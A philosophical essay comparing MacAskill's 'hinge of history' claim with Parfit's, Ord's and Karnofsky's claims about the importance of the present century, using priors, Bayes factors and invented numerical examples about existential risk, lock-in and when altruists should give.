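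MacAskill could answer that he never meant influentialness to settle the question alone. In Trammell's model it is one of several factors, and the growth of the fund affects the result separately. This answer keeps his definition intact, but it means that a donor who learned that HH was false would still have to estimate how much of her money would survive before deciding whether to save it.

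## MacAskill's two arguments against the claim, and the replies

MacAskill makes two arguments against the hinge of history claim that do not depend on the details of its definition. The first is that so few people can be among the most influential ever that we would need extraordinary evidence to show that we are among them. The second is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge, so the most influential people are probably still to come.

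### A prior of one in a million trillion

MacAskill takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption, a principle that Bostrom named. Under it, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who will ever live, before you look at any evidence about your own position. If *m* people out of *n* have some property, your prior probability of having it is *m*/*n*. Mogensen gives the example of a party where the host secretly admires 4 of the 20 guests. Each guest should start with a 20 per cent probability of being one of the four, and a 5 per cent probability of being the guest the host admires most.

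To apply this to HH, MacAskill estimates how many people are still to come. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. Even with only a billion people per century, that makes 10¹⁶ people. If humanity also settled one in a thousand of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, with as many people at each, there would be about 10²⁴. The prior probability that we are among the million most influential is then

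10⁶/10²⁴ = 1/10¹⁸,

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row. He does not need so large a population, however. With a mere hundred trillion people to come, the prior would still be only one in 100 million, roughly the chance of winning a lottery.

Philosophers disagree about whether to add a further principle, that you should favour theories on which more people exist. MacAskill accepts this principle, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he assumes a vast population from the start and asks only where in that population we are.

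### Cards in perfect order

A very low prior is not enough to refute a claim. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, the chance of any particular sequence is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet one look at the table should convince you that you got the sequence you see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit, you should suspect that the pack wasn't shuffled. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that sequence as any other, but even if you had put the chance of an unshuffled pack at one in a million, it would be a far better explanation than luck.

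MacAskill calls claims like HH "fishy" because they are improbable and there is another explanation, not wildly improbable itself, for why they seem true. For HH, that explanation is that we have reasoned badly. He remarks in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that we would not have the same reason to doubt ourselves if we had concluded that we live in the 1,047th most influential century.

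MacAskill gives several reasons to expect bad reasoning here. Events around us are more vivid than the distant past or future. The Chinese statesman Li Si, urging the king of Qin to conquer his rivals at once, called the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want more work on extinction risk, among whom MacAskill includes Parfit and himself, may also exaggerate the case for it without realising. People have often overestimated the dangers of new technology, including trains and bicycles, though he admits his evidence for this is anecdotal.

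Li Si is an awkward example, because Qin did unify China, with effects that long outlasted its brief dynasty. If he was wrong, he was wrong about how the moment ranked against 10,000 ages, not about whether it mattered. The example still suits MacAskill's purpose fairly well, since the hinge of history claim is also about ranking.

### How much evidence HH needs

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely we would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these two likelihoods:

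P(evidence | claim true)/P(evidence | claim false).

Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the odds after considering the evidence. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the claim given the evidence divided by the probability of its opposite given the evidence. Those are the final odds, which already include the prior. His calculation uses the correct definition.)

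To get from a prior of one in 100 million to a probability of one in 10, the odds must rise from about 1:100,000,000 to 1:9, which requires a Bayes factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. A prior of one in 10¹⁸ would require a factor of about 10¹⁷. By comparison, a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive".

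MacAskill doubts that the arguments for a time of perils or an imminent lock-in are anywhere near strong enough. They are informal and concern events that have not happened, and few outside critics had examined them closely when he wrote. He acknowledges that he does not go through them in detail.

The 2019 post roughly estimates how strong such arguments are. If we really lived at the most influential time, we would almost certainly have evidence that seemed to show it. But people at the birth of Christianity, during the Reformation or in the world wars could have thought they had such evidence too. If people have such seeming evidence in one century out of every hundred, the Bayes factor is 1/0.01, or 100, which would raise a prior of one in 100,000 only to about one in 1,000. After weighing some more general considerations, MacAskill put his own probability between 0.1 and 1 per cent,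 but said that this range felt "very made-up and very unstable".

The factor of 100 depends heavily on how one describes the evidence. Many centuries have seemed momentous, but people have had weapons they seriously thought might end humanity only since 1945. That more specific evidence would be stronger, though perhaps not by much, because we must compare our century with future ones as well as past ones. If people can still destroy themselves 50,000 years from now, having such weapons does little to make our century unusual. It does so only if the danger soon passes, which is the hardest part of Ord's view to establish.

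### Ord's different prior

In a comment on the 2019 post, Ord agreed that the evidence probably could not meet so high a standard, but he thought the standard was wrong. MacAskill treated every century as equally likely to be the most influential. Ord thought the probability should fall over time, because extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out later ones.

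He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to an event that has the same unknown chance of happening in every period. If all possible values of that chance are equally likely at the start, and *n* periods pass without the event, the probability that it happens in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so if nothing decisive has happened yet, the probability for this century is one in 2,002. Ord prefers a version that uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near zero or one. The probability is then 1/(2*n* + 2), or one in 4,002.

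Those figures count every century equally, but Ord prefers to count lives. By that measure, the next century amounts to about a twentieth of human history so far. The probability of a decisive event then becomes roughly 5 per cent on Laplace's rule and 2.5 per cent on the Jeffreys prior. Raising the probability from 5 to 10 per cent takes a Bayes factor of only about 2, which is weaker evidence than a single ordinary medical trial provides.

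MacAskill replied that the rule gives the wrong answers for most superlatives. The first person who ever lived would have to give herself a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The probabilities also fail to add up to 1. Suppose you are the first of exactly three people. On Laplace's rule, the total probability that one of the three is the most influential is

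½ + (½ × ⅓) + (½ × ⅔ × ¼) = ¾,

although one of them has to be.

The missing quarter is the probability that no decisive event happens in any of the three lifetimes. That probability makes sense for an event such as lock-in, which may never happen, but not for strength, because someone must be the strongest. Ord replied along these lines, saying he would apply the rule only where the population's size is radically uncertain or where an early event prevents later ones, not to an arbitrary superlative in a population of known size. His rule therefore estimates the chance of a decisive event this century. Concluding that the people alive at the time are the most influential requires a further step. Ord thinks most people would grant that step for extinction. MacAskill does not always grant it, because a lock-in might be likely now yet beyond our power to affect.

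Ord also argued that MacAskill's prior makes extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before we look at any evidence. MacAskill's original post supposed that civilisation had a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years. Another critic calculated that, if each century is equally dangerous, this requires a risk of about one in a billion per century, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that the risk was so low. MacAskill later revised the post so that the low prior is conditional on civilisation lasting, which removes this difficulty but narrows the claim.

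Ord's prior also has a problem, because it leads us to expect a decisive event much earlier than now. If we count in centuries, Laplace's rule gives only a one in 2,001 chance of no decisive event in the first 2,000. MacAskill suggested that so many quiet centuries should make us favour priors on which such events are rare. Ord conceded that the figure was evidence against his prior, though not quite enough to rule it out, and that starting from a mixture of priors might reduce or even eliminate the effect he had described. If we instead count in units of a twentieth of all the lives so far, the chance of no event up to now is one in 21, which barely counts against the prior. This dependence on the choice of units is a weakness of the whole method.

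Another commenter on the 2019 post suggested averaging over many simple patterns in which influence stays level, rises, falls, or peaks near one end of history. After accounting for the fact that earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse, the commenter guessed that there was a 2 per cent chance that the most influential moment would fall in the next ten centuries, or 0.2 per cent per century. This was within the range MacAskill had given for his own view.

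MacAskill did not pursue the question in the chapter. In a footnote, he calls Ord's proposal "a red herring" and says the ongoing risk of extinction or lock-in belongs in the rate at which we discount the future, not in influentialness. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a set of notes on the chapter, calls this odd because the chapter makes little other use of the model that contains that discount rate. It also calls the lack of a detailed discussion of priors regrettable. This is a real gap, because the argument depends mostly on the choice of prior.

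### Mogensen: survival and the average of 1/*N*

Mogensen accepts the self-sampling assumption for the sake of argument. He objects that the low prior applies to HH, which assumes humanity will survive, and not to Parfit's claim, which makes no such assumption. He accuses MacAskill of distorting the issue or at least changing the subject.

The argument fails if we replace the premise that the future population *will* be astronomical with the weaker premise that its expected size is. Someone who fears extinction can accept the weaker premise, but the prior depends on the average of 1/*N*, not on 1 divided by the average of *N*.

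A raffle shows the difference. You hold one ticket, and the organisers are equally likely to have sold 10 tickets or 1,000. The average number sold is 505, but your chance of winning is half of one in 10 plus half of one in 1,000, or about 5 per cent, rather than one in 505. Nearly all of that chance comes from the 10-ticket case, which adds little to the average.

Let *N* be the number of people who are alive now or still to come, counted in millions. If *N* is some number *n*, the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is 1/*n*. Averaging over all the possible values of *n* gives

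P = Σ (1/*n*) × P(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*).

Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, however many people might live if humanity survives. This is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

William Kiely had made the same point about centuries in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent in every century, we should expect about a hundred more centuries, but the prior probability that this one is the most influential of those remaining is 4.65 per cent, not 1 per cent. MacAskill admitted that he had used the wrong kind of average, but argued that the correction made no practical difference. The extra probability comes from futures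 in which few people live, and being the most influential person matters much less when there are few people to influence. He therefore thought longtermists should assume a large future and set the prior on that assumption.

He is right about where the extra probability comes from. In Mogensen's example, almost all of it comes from the case in which we are the last generation, where being among the top million of 7.7 billion people is unremarkable. The correction does not make HH itself more likely. But Kiely replied that we cannot set the short futures aside, because a future may be short only because people failed to prevent a disaster they could have stopped, and those people had the chance to bring about a vast future. MacAskill's own definition supports this reply, because it counts what people can do, whether or not they do it. If our world ends in 2090 because nobody paid for a safeguard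 that would have saved it, HH will be false, but a donor in 2026 will have had as good an opportunity as anyone ever has.

MacAskill could also compare us with people in the past. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most one in 100,000. Mogensen does not think this helps, because a donor can pass money only forwards in time. MacAskill also believes that we *are* more influential than earlier people, and his other argument relies on that belief.

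### Is it strange to be influential, or to be early?

Another critic argued in 2020 that MacAskill had found something surprising but misidentified it. If 10²⁴ people will eventually live, the surprising fact is that we are among the first 100 billion or so. On the self-sampling assumption, the chance of that was only one in 10¹³. Yet anyone who expects such a future already believes we are this early, without asking for evidence with a Bayes factor in the trillions.

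If the million most influential people all live early, MacAskill's figure of one in 10¹⁸ splits into two parts:

(10¹¹/10²⁴) × (10⁶/10¹¹) = 10⁻¹³ × 10⁻⁵.

Our place in history accounts for the factor of 10⁻¹³. The remaining factor, one in 100,000, is the chance of being among the million most influential of the first 100 billion people. Someone who thought it only 1 per cent likely that the most influential people all live early would start from a prior of about one in 10 million, a hundred billion times higher than MacAskill's figure.

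Early people could plausibly matter more than later ones, because a small population on one planet can die out, while a civilisation spread over many stars cannot easily lose everything at once. Carl Shulman, who commented on the 2019 post, added that one person's share of resources has an astronomically smaller effect as the population grows, and that lock-in may happen long before most people are born.

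MacAskill accepts much of this. In the chapter he treats the advantages of living early as evidence that should raise a low prior, instead of building them into the prior, and he told commenters that the difference matters little. If so, it is misleading to expect the arguments for a time of perils or a lock-in to supply a Bayes factor of 10 million on their own, because plain facts about our position can supply much of it. He does reject one advantage of living early, having more of the future ahead, as too small to matter, because the very first person has only twice as many lives to come as the person halfway through history.

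Our living so early in history might itself be suspicious. The future may be short after all, or we may be living in a computer simulation that later people run because they find our period interesting. MacAskill included a version of the simulation argument in 2019 but was reluctant to rely on it. He preferred the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments for HH are not very strong.

Shulman asked whether the same reasoning would also produce an overwhelming prior against saving, which would count against MacAskill's practical conclusion. If investments can grow for thousands of years, people alive today are among the first who could make them, and so have far more power over the future than almost anyone who comes later. MacAskill leaves investing out of his definition of influentialness, so this power does not count in favour of HH. But having it would be just as strange a coincidence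 as the one he objects to. Anyone who distrusts every argument that gives us an exceptional position should also distrust the argument for a 1,000-year fund.

### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's other argument is inductive, and he offers it as evidence against HH whatever one's prior. He asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 with some money to give away should have tried to improve the long-run future directly or passed the money on to us.

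He thinks it is fairly clear that we should prefer the money. The person in 1600 had few opportunities, since nobody then knew about the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes or could have done anything about it. They probably believed witches could summon storms and mice grew spontaneously in piles of straw. Most important for MacAskill, they probably thought slavery was natural and heretics deserved violent punishment, so even a sincere effort to do good could have gone badly wrong.

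MacAskill thinks people today can also do more good with the same resources than people in 1920 or 1970 could, though this comparison is less one-sided. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. We still do not know how big a disaster it would take to kill everyone, how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. If people keep learning, our successors should be able to do more good with the same resources than we can.

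MacAskill finds a similar pattern in efforts to help people alive at the time, even though one might expect the best opportunities to run out as the world gets richer. In the 1920s donors could not buy cheap lifesaving medicine for the world's poorest people, because the technology did not exist. By the 1970s it did, and eradicating smallpox turned out to be extraordinarily good value, although donors could not have been confident of that beforehand.

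MacAskill denies that this reasoning implies every generation should wait. He argues that the growth of knowledge will eventually slow down and that each delay leaves less of the future to improve, so at some point the losses from waiting will exceed the gains.

Mogensen points out that MacAskill says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, or people in 1200 more than those in 800. Nearly all of MacAskill's comparisons are between the present and some earlier time. They support the claim that we are unusually influential compared with everyone before us, which is very improbable under the self-sampling assumption. So MacAskill's inductive argument relies on the kind of claim that his base-rate argument gives us reason to distrust.

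Mogensen also finds it surprising that influence would rise over time, since earlier people shape the world that later people inherit. He thinks it can rise only because MacAskill's measure leaves out the good that people do by investing. A donor needs to know how spending compares with investing, so a rise in the good that spending does is not by itself a reason to save. MacAskill describes how poor the opportunities for direct spending were in 1600, but opportunities for investing may have been just as poor. To support waiting, MacAskill would need evidence that direct spending has a smaller advantage over investing now than it will have later.

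Crowding raises another problem, because influentialness measures the good that an *extra* unit of resources does, which falls as more people work on the same thing. Shulman argued in response to the 2019 post that founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics does far more good per person than enlarging it by 1 per cent later. He thought it quite plausible that an altruist could have done more to reduce long-run risks in 1960 than today. People at the time could have known about several of these risks, because computing pioneers had discussed very powerful AI and scientists had worried about germ warfare for decades. MacAskill agreed that he had been too quick to say otherwise, and in the chapter he accepts that people could have known about some of these dangers in 1920 or 1970.

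If Shulman is right, the spread of knowledge helps each person choose better but also brings in others who take the best opportunities first. MacAskill said the present might be especially influential because concern for the very long run exists but is still rare. He called this a pretty good argument that he had left off his list.

His appeal to moral progress is also open to question. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* raises the possibility that moral views change with fashion rather than improve, and that recent societies seem better to us because their views are closer to ours. A donor who believed this would have less reason to leave her money to people in 2400, who may want quite different things than she does.

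An upward trend in influence, even if real, cannot show that the peak is far away. Knowledge gained in 2200 will be of little use if a lock-in in 2100 has already fixed the long-term future. In that case, influence would rise until the lock-in and then collapse, and the record up to now would look just as MacAskill describes it. The inductive argument is reasonable for someone who expects no lock-in soon, but those who do expect one have already given their reason for thinking that the trend will break.

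### Living on a single planet

MacAskill concedes that two features of the present count in favour of HH. One is that everyone still lives on the same planet. If humanity spreads to other stars, almost everyone who ever lives will live in a much larger civilisation, which would make our time objectively unusual.

MacAskill sees three ways in which living on one planet could make us more influential. A single disaster could kill everyone. Each person's resources are a much larger share of the total than they would be in an interstellar civilisation. And people can communicate almost instantly with nearly everyone else, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years to arrive.

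Parfit's explicit argument, the danger of a single disaster, is the weakest of these. MacAskill puts the chance of a major asteroid collision at about one in 100 million per year. Astronomers have found all the nearby asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and over 95 per cent of those larger than 1 kilometre. Many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and people are more numerous, more widespread and better equipped than those mammals were. If an impact destroyed civilisation without killing everyone, MacAskill thinks the survivors would very probably rebuild it. He notes that people developed agriculture independently in several places, and that one American mine still holds more recoverable coal than the world used between 1770 and 1830. Like Thorstad, he thinks a second planet would offer little protection from the dangers people create.

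The small size of today's civilisation is a much better reason to believe HH. If 100 million planets each had a billion inhabitants, 10¹⁷ people would be alive. One person among today's 8 billion has a share of humanity more than 10 million times as large as one person among those 10¹⁷. MacAskill says this should cause a "major update" towards HH.

But everyone who lives before humanity spreads out has this advantage. The rapid growth of the past 250 years could slow, and MacAskill thinks people may remain mostly on Earth for thousands or even tens of thousands of years. They could then spend a long time within the solar system, where messages between the inner settlements take hours at most. If this period lasts for 10,000 years, a person born in the year 9000 will share our advantage. The advantage therefore gives us a strong reason to think that we are more influential than people in a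 galactic civilisation, but hardly any reason to think that we are more influential than our great-grandchildren.

### Fast growth and the burden of proof

The other feature is fast economic and technological growth, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument for HH. He accepts that growth at anything like today's rate cannot continue for another 10,000 years. If particular inventions will decide humanity's future, people are more likely to discover one of them while technology is advancing quickly. He says that anyone who sees at least a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should also see at least a 10 per cent chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

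This concession greatly weakens the claim that HH needs extraordinary evidence, at least when we compare centuries instead of people. Spreading a 10 per cent probability evenly over the hundred centuries in 10,000 years gives this century a probability of one in 1,000. Raising that to one in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 110, which is still strong evidence but roughly a hundred thousand times smaller than the 10 million MacAskill asked for.

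Karnofsky makes a related point in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, an August 2021 essay on Cold Takes. He accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But he thinks transformative AI in the next few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds, so the methods used to forecast it do not have to meet an impossible standard.

If growth can stay this fast for only about eighty centuries, as he estimates, the burden could be much lower. Someone who was certain that the decisive century was one of the eighty, and knew nothing else, would give ours a probability of one in 80. A Bayes factor of 9 would raise this to one in 10. If they were only 10 per cent certain, they would need a factor of about 89.

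The reply shows that we should not dismiss a forecast of transformative AI before looking at the evidence, but it does not show that this century is the most important, because later centuries may bring equally large changes.

MacAskill's main reservation is that fast growth distinguishes the next few thousand years from the millions that may follow, but not this century from the next. He adds that rapid change could even make longtermists less influential. In a stable world they could take on neglected projects that produce benefits only after centuries, but nobody can plan reliably that far ahead when technology keeps changing. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, and that growing knowledge makes it more likely that they will come after us.

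That conclusion is far from his original figure. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* observes that the prior loses most of its force once the question is limited to the next thousand years. Suppose that altruists should spend most of their money during one 20-year period in that time. The prior probability that we are in that period is 20/1,000, or one in 50. That is low enough to justify some scepticism, but ordinary evidence could overcome it, and it might even be high enough to justify spending a little now without further evidence. A donor would have to compare actual opportunities, interest rates and risks to decide how much.

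### Which arguments reach the other claims

The prior of one in a million trillion applies only to HH, because only HH combines an astronomical population with a ranking of individual people. A less extreme prior applies to anyone who ranks the present against the whole of a long future. If humanity lasts a billion years, three centuries chosen at random have a 3 in 10 million chance of including the most important one. Parfit can reply that he does not assume humanity will last, and that a danger that either ends history or passes is likely to come early.

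The base-rate argument is stronger against Karnofsky's galactic sense than against his human sense. The galactic sense requires both a lasting civilisation and a single century in which its values become fixed. The human sense compares this century only with others in which humans are the main force in events, and there may not be many more of those. The argument is weakest against Ord's claim that existential risk is higher now than ever before, because that claim compares the present with the past, for which we have some records, and doesn't depend on how many people are still to come.

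The argument that we should distrust our own reasoning, by contrast, applies to all four claims. A tendency to exaggerate the importance of our own time could inflate Ord's one-in-six estimate or Karnofsky's forecasts as easily as it could inflate confidence in HH. Both give detailed arguments that critics can check, which is a partial safeguard. But the largest part of Ord's estimate concerns technologies with no track record, where bias would be hard to detect.

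The argument from growing knowledge barely weakens Parfit's or Ord's claim, because people can determine the future without understanding what they are doing. It weakens Karnofsky's somewhat, because he counts a century as important only if the people living in it can find actions that help. But waiting for wiser successors would not help. If humans stop being the main force in events this century, those successors may know far more than we do about how the change should have gone, but they will have no chance to use that knowledge.

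## Which claims imply which others

If Parfit's claim implies HH, MacAskill cannot refute HH without also refuting Parfit's claim. The table compares the claims on the four questions from the election example and, in its last column, on whether they can be true only if humanity survives.

| Claim | Which period? | What is unusually large? | Compared with what? | How confident? | Must humanity survive? |
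|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hinge of history | The next few centuries | Danger, and how much of the future depends on the outcome | All of human history, including the future | Gives no probability, but states it without qualification in two books | No |
| Ord's Precipice | From 1945 until a few centuries from now at most | Existential risk | Mainly the past | About three in four for his whole account | No |
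| Karnofsky, human sense | This century | Humans' chance to shape what comes after them | All other centuries in which humans are the main force | At least one in two if PASTA arrives, so at least one in three overall (2021) | No |
| Karnofsky, galactic sense | This century | How far the values that will govern the galaxy become fixed | All centuries, for all intelligent life in the galaxy | At least one in four if PASTA arrives, so at least one in six overall (2021) | No, but some civilisation must |
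| HH | The lifetimes of people alive today | Expected good per unit of direct spending | Everyone who will ever live | MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely | Yes |

If humanity died out soon, Parfit's and Ord's warnings would have been justified and HH would be false, as Mogensen observes. Whether Karnofsky's claim would be true depends partly on which sense is meant. In explaining the human sense, Cold Takes allows that civilisation could "end entirely" this century, in which case people would still have had their chance to prevent it. The galactic sense requires a lasting civilisation, but not necessarily a human one. If a hostile AI system killed everyone in 2070 and then filled the galaxy in pursuit of its own goals, the galactic sense would be true, and HH would be false unless the machines counted as people.

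### Three invented centuries

An example with numbers shows how far apart the claims can come. Its figures are pure invention, not anyone's estimates.

Suppose people in the 21st century have dangerous new weapons they only partly understand. By the 22nd century, the danger has eased and most donors have lost interest, but the few people still working on the long-run future know much more about it. In the 23rd century, humanity writes a permanent constitution for its settlements around other stars, and a great many people try to influence the text. Existential risk was lower in every century before these three and is negligible afterwards.

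| | 21st century | 22nd century | 23rd century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of the future's value that people settle (out of 100 points) | 25 | 20 | 50 |
| Resources aimed at settling it well (units) | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Chance of choosing well | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Influence per unit of resources | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Later centuries settle the remaining 5 points. To get the last row, multiply the share by the chance of choosing well and divide by the resources:

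21st century: 25 × 0.4/10 = 1.0

22nd century: 20 × 0.8/5 = 3.2

23rd century: 50 × 0.8/50 = 0.8.

Dividing by the resources allows for crowding, on the assumption that each doubling of them does the same amount of extra good.

Risk peaks in the 21st century, influence in the 22nd and importance in the 23rd. Parfit is right about this world, because the three centuries together carry a 27 per cent risk of catastrophe and settle 95 of the 100 points. Ord is also right, because risk is higher in the 21st century than ever before and falls if humanity survives. But the 21st century is not the most important, because the 23rd settles twice as much. Karnofsky also cares whether people can find actions that help, so he might prefer to multiply each century's share by the chance that people in it choose well. The results are 10, 16 and 40, so the 23rd century still comes first. HH is also false,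 because a donor born in 2110 can do more than three times as much good with the same money as a donor today.

A donor today should also allow for the chance that nobody reaches the later centuries, which MacAskill counts in the discount rate rather than in influentialness. Humanity has an 85 per cent chance of surviving the 21st century, so the 22nd century's figure falls from 3.2 to 2.7. It has a 76.5 per cent chance of surviving both the 21st and 22nd centuries, so the 23rd's figure falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The order stays the same, and the 22nd century would lose its lead over the 21st only if the risk this century were more than about 69 per cent.

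Crowding makes a bigger difference. If people in the 21st century were certain to choose well, their influence would rise only to 2.5. But if they put 3 units of resources into the problem instead of 10, their influence would rise to 3.3 and overtake the 22nd century's, even though the danger and the share settled would stay the same. So HH can depend on how many other people are working on a problem, which doesn't directly affect whether Parfit or Ord is right.

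Measuring a century's importance by how much of the future is still open when it begins cannot show that the present is special. An outcome that is possible later must already have been possible before, so no century can score higher than an earlier one. The 21st century has 100 points open, against 75 for the 22nd and 55 for the 23rd, but the Stone Age would have at least as many as the 21st.

### Danger that nobody can reduce

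Suppose that a laboratory accident in the 1990s released a microbe that now lives deep under the sea floor. It has a one in six chance of reaching the surface before 2100 and killing everyone. If it doesn't, it will die out. Nobody can reach it or change the odds.

In this case, existential risk is higher than ever before and will fall if humanity survives, so Ord's claims about risk hold. Half of Parfit's claim holds: the period is extremely dangerous and everything depends on how it ends, but acting wisely will not help. Karnofsky's thesis fails, as it does in his example of the unstoppable asteroid, and HH fails too. The century isn't important even in the sense of settling a large share of the future's value, because the outcome depends on luck rather than on what people do.

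Ord excludes cases like this in the introduction to his book. He writes that the greatest risks come from human action, "and they can be addressed by human action", so whether humanity survives is a choice humanity will make. Without the premise that people can address these risks, he could still call this the most dangerous era of human history, but he would have much less reason to call it the most important. The premise is also less obvious than it sounds, because people cannot always undo what they have done, as in the microbe case.

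Even with the premise, HH does not follow. Ord dedicates his book partly to the seven billion people then alive, whose actions, he writes, may determine civilisation's fate. They might well determine it together even if almost none of them could do much alone. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy had agreed that the United States would attack Cuba at once if a U-2 spy plane was shot down. When Soviet forces shot one down, he called off the attack. He did not know that they had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons on the island for use against an invasion. Kennedy had enormous influence that day, but a teacher in Ohio with $1,000 to give away had almost none. To infer HH from the danger, we would have to add that people with ordinary resources can reduce the danger now, and that they can do more good by reducing it than people at almost any other time could do with the same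 resources.

### Lock-in without danger

In the opposite case, the events of a century settle nearly everything about the future, but existential risk is low. Suppose weapons and pathogens had never been able to threaten humanity as a whole, so existential risk had stayed at its natural level. In 2080 the world's governments adopt a constitution that will bind every future settlement, and incorruptible machines will enforce it. All the drafts they choose from are decent, but some would lead to a much better future than others.

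In that case, this century is the most important there will ever be, and Karnofsky's thesis is true in the galactic sense. Ord's claim is false because there is no unusual risk. The next few centuries are decisive, as Parfit says, but not dangerous.

Whether HH is true depends on how the governments write the constitution. If seven ministers draft it in private, other altruists have no unusual influence. But if the drafting committee reads every letter from the public and receives only forty, someone who sends a well-argued letter may be one of the most influential people who will ever live.

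Ord's claim would hold again if some of the drafts were worse, for example if there were a one in six chance that the governments would adopt a constitution under which most people would live as slaves for ever. Adopting that constitution would be an existential catastrophe as well as a lock-in. Someone who believes in value lock-in can therefore agree with Ord about the level of risk, but only if they think a terrible outcome is fairly likely.

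### Danger spread over three centuries

In this case the 21st, 22nd and 23rd centuries each carry Ord's one in six risk, after which the risk is negligible. Humanity's chance of surviving all three is

(5/6)³ = 0.58.

Parfit and Ord are right again. But seen from today, no century offers a better chance to protect the future than the others, because removing the risk from any one of them raises the chance of survival from 58 per cent to (5/6)², or 69 per cent. It doesn't follow that this century is the most important. HH doesn't follow either, since people in 2250 may have an equally good chance to help and more knowledge to guide them.

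This century would regain its special importance if precautions lasted, for example if each generation could halve the risk in its own century and its precautions went on halving the risk in later ones.

| Who halves the risk | Chance of surviving all three centuries | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% | – |
| People in the 21st century, for one century only | 64% | 6 points |
| People in the 21st century, permanently | 77% | 19 points |
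| People in the 22nd century, permanently | 70% | 12 points |
| People in the 23rd century, permanently | 64% | 6 points |

If precautions last, those who act first protect more of the dangerous period, so the present matters most even though it is no more dangerous than the next two centuries. If precautions wear off within a few decades, this advantage disappears. Ord hopes for lasting norms and institutions, so he can use the premise that precautions last, but he then has to defend it against a mixed record that includes expired arms control treaties.

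HH would still need more. If a thousand organisations were already building these institutions, one more donor might add very little.

### Later people who know more

Now suppose that the 21st century settles 60 of the 100 points and the 22nd settles 10, with 10 units of resources used in each. People today can see that a great deal is at stake, but they have a one in ten chance of choosing well, while people in the 22nd century will have a nine in ten chance. Influence per unit of resources is 60 × 0.1/10 = 0.6 now and 10 × 0.9/10 = 0.9 later.

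This century is by far the more important of the two, so Parfit is right if it is also dangerous. But HH is false, because people in the 22nd century are more influential. MacAskill's distinction between pivotal and influential times fits the case exactly. Karnofsky's thesis is harder to judge, because this century settles more than any other but scores only 6 against the 22nd century's 9 when we allow for the chance of choosing well.

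If humanity has at least a two in three chance of reaching the next century, a donor today does more good by saving her money for a minor question then than by spending it now on the biggest question there has ever been. This is because money does so little good now. Her savings won't help with the big question, since people will have settled it before anyone spends them.

HH would follow again if people today could learn enough in time. They would draw level once their chance of choosing well reached 0.15, since 60 × 0.15/10 = 0.9. Research that raised it from 0.1 to 0.2 would put them well ahead. HH can therefore hold even if our descendants are wiser than we are, as long as we know enough, or can soon learn enough, about an unusually large question.

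### Stronger and weaker claims

A claim that implies another is at least as strong as the other, so nobody should think it more probable. Most of the implications between these claims hold only under some condition.

| If this is true | this follows | on condition that |
|---|---|---|
| HH | We are among the most influential people of the next 1,000 years | "Among the most influential" means a fixed number, such as the top million |
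| Karnofsky's thesis in the galactic sense | His thesis in the human sense | Humans as we know them stop being the main force in events this century |
| This century settles more of the future than any other | The next few centuries settle more than any other period of the same length | This century settles more than half of the total |
| Ord's whole account | Parfit's claim | Risk falls a long way and stays low |
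| Parfit's claim | The next few centuries are more dangerous than any earlier period of the same length | No further condition |

The condition matters for HH because HH is about a fraction of all the people who will ever live, not a fixed number of them. If 10²⁴ people will live, the top trillionth contains a trillion of them, which is more than MacAskill expects to live in the next 1,000 years. Everyone in that period could qualify, so we could be in the top trillionth and still rank anywhere among our near descendants.

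The condition on the galactic sense matters less in practice, because Karnofsky expects in Cold Takes that digital people or AI systems will take over before the values become fixed. His rough probabilities are also consistent with the galactic claim implying the human one, since he gives the galactic claim the lower probability. But if ordinary humans fixed the galaxy's values and went on running everything, this would be the most important century for all intelligent life without the transition that defines the human sense.

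The most important century need not belong to the most important few centuries. Suppose that, out of 100 points, this century settles 40 and the next two settle 2 each, while three consecutive centuries in the distant future settle 18, 19 and 19. This century settles more than any other, but the three later centuries together settle 56 points, compared with 44 for this century and the next two. That cannot happen if this century settles more than half the total, as it would in a complete lock-in. The periods compared must be the same length, because a longer period always settles at least as much as any shorter period within it.

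HH cannot be ranked with the claims about danger and importance, because it neither implies them nor follows from them. The invented centuries show that those claims can be true while HH is false. For the reverse case, suppose that this century settles only 2 points, with half a unit of resources at work and no doubt about what to do. Influence per unit is then 2 × 1/0.5 = 4, higher than in any of the invented centuries. If no later century could match it, the people doing that work would be among the most influential ever, even though the century was safe and unimportant.

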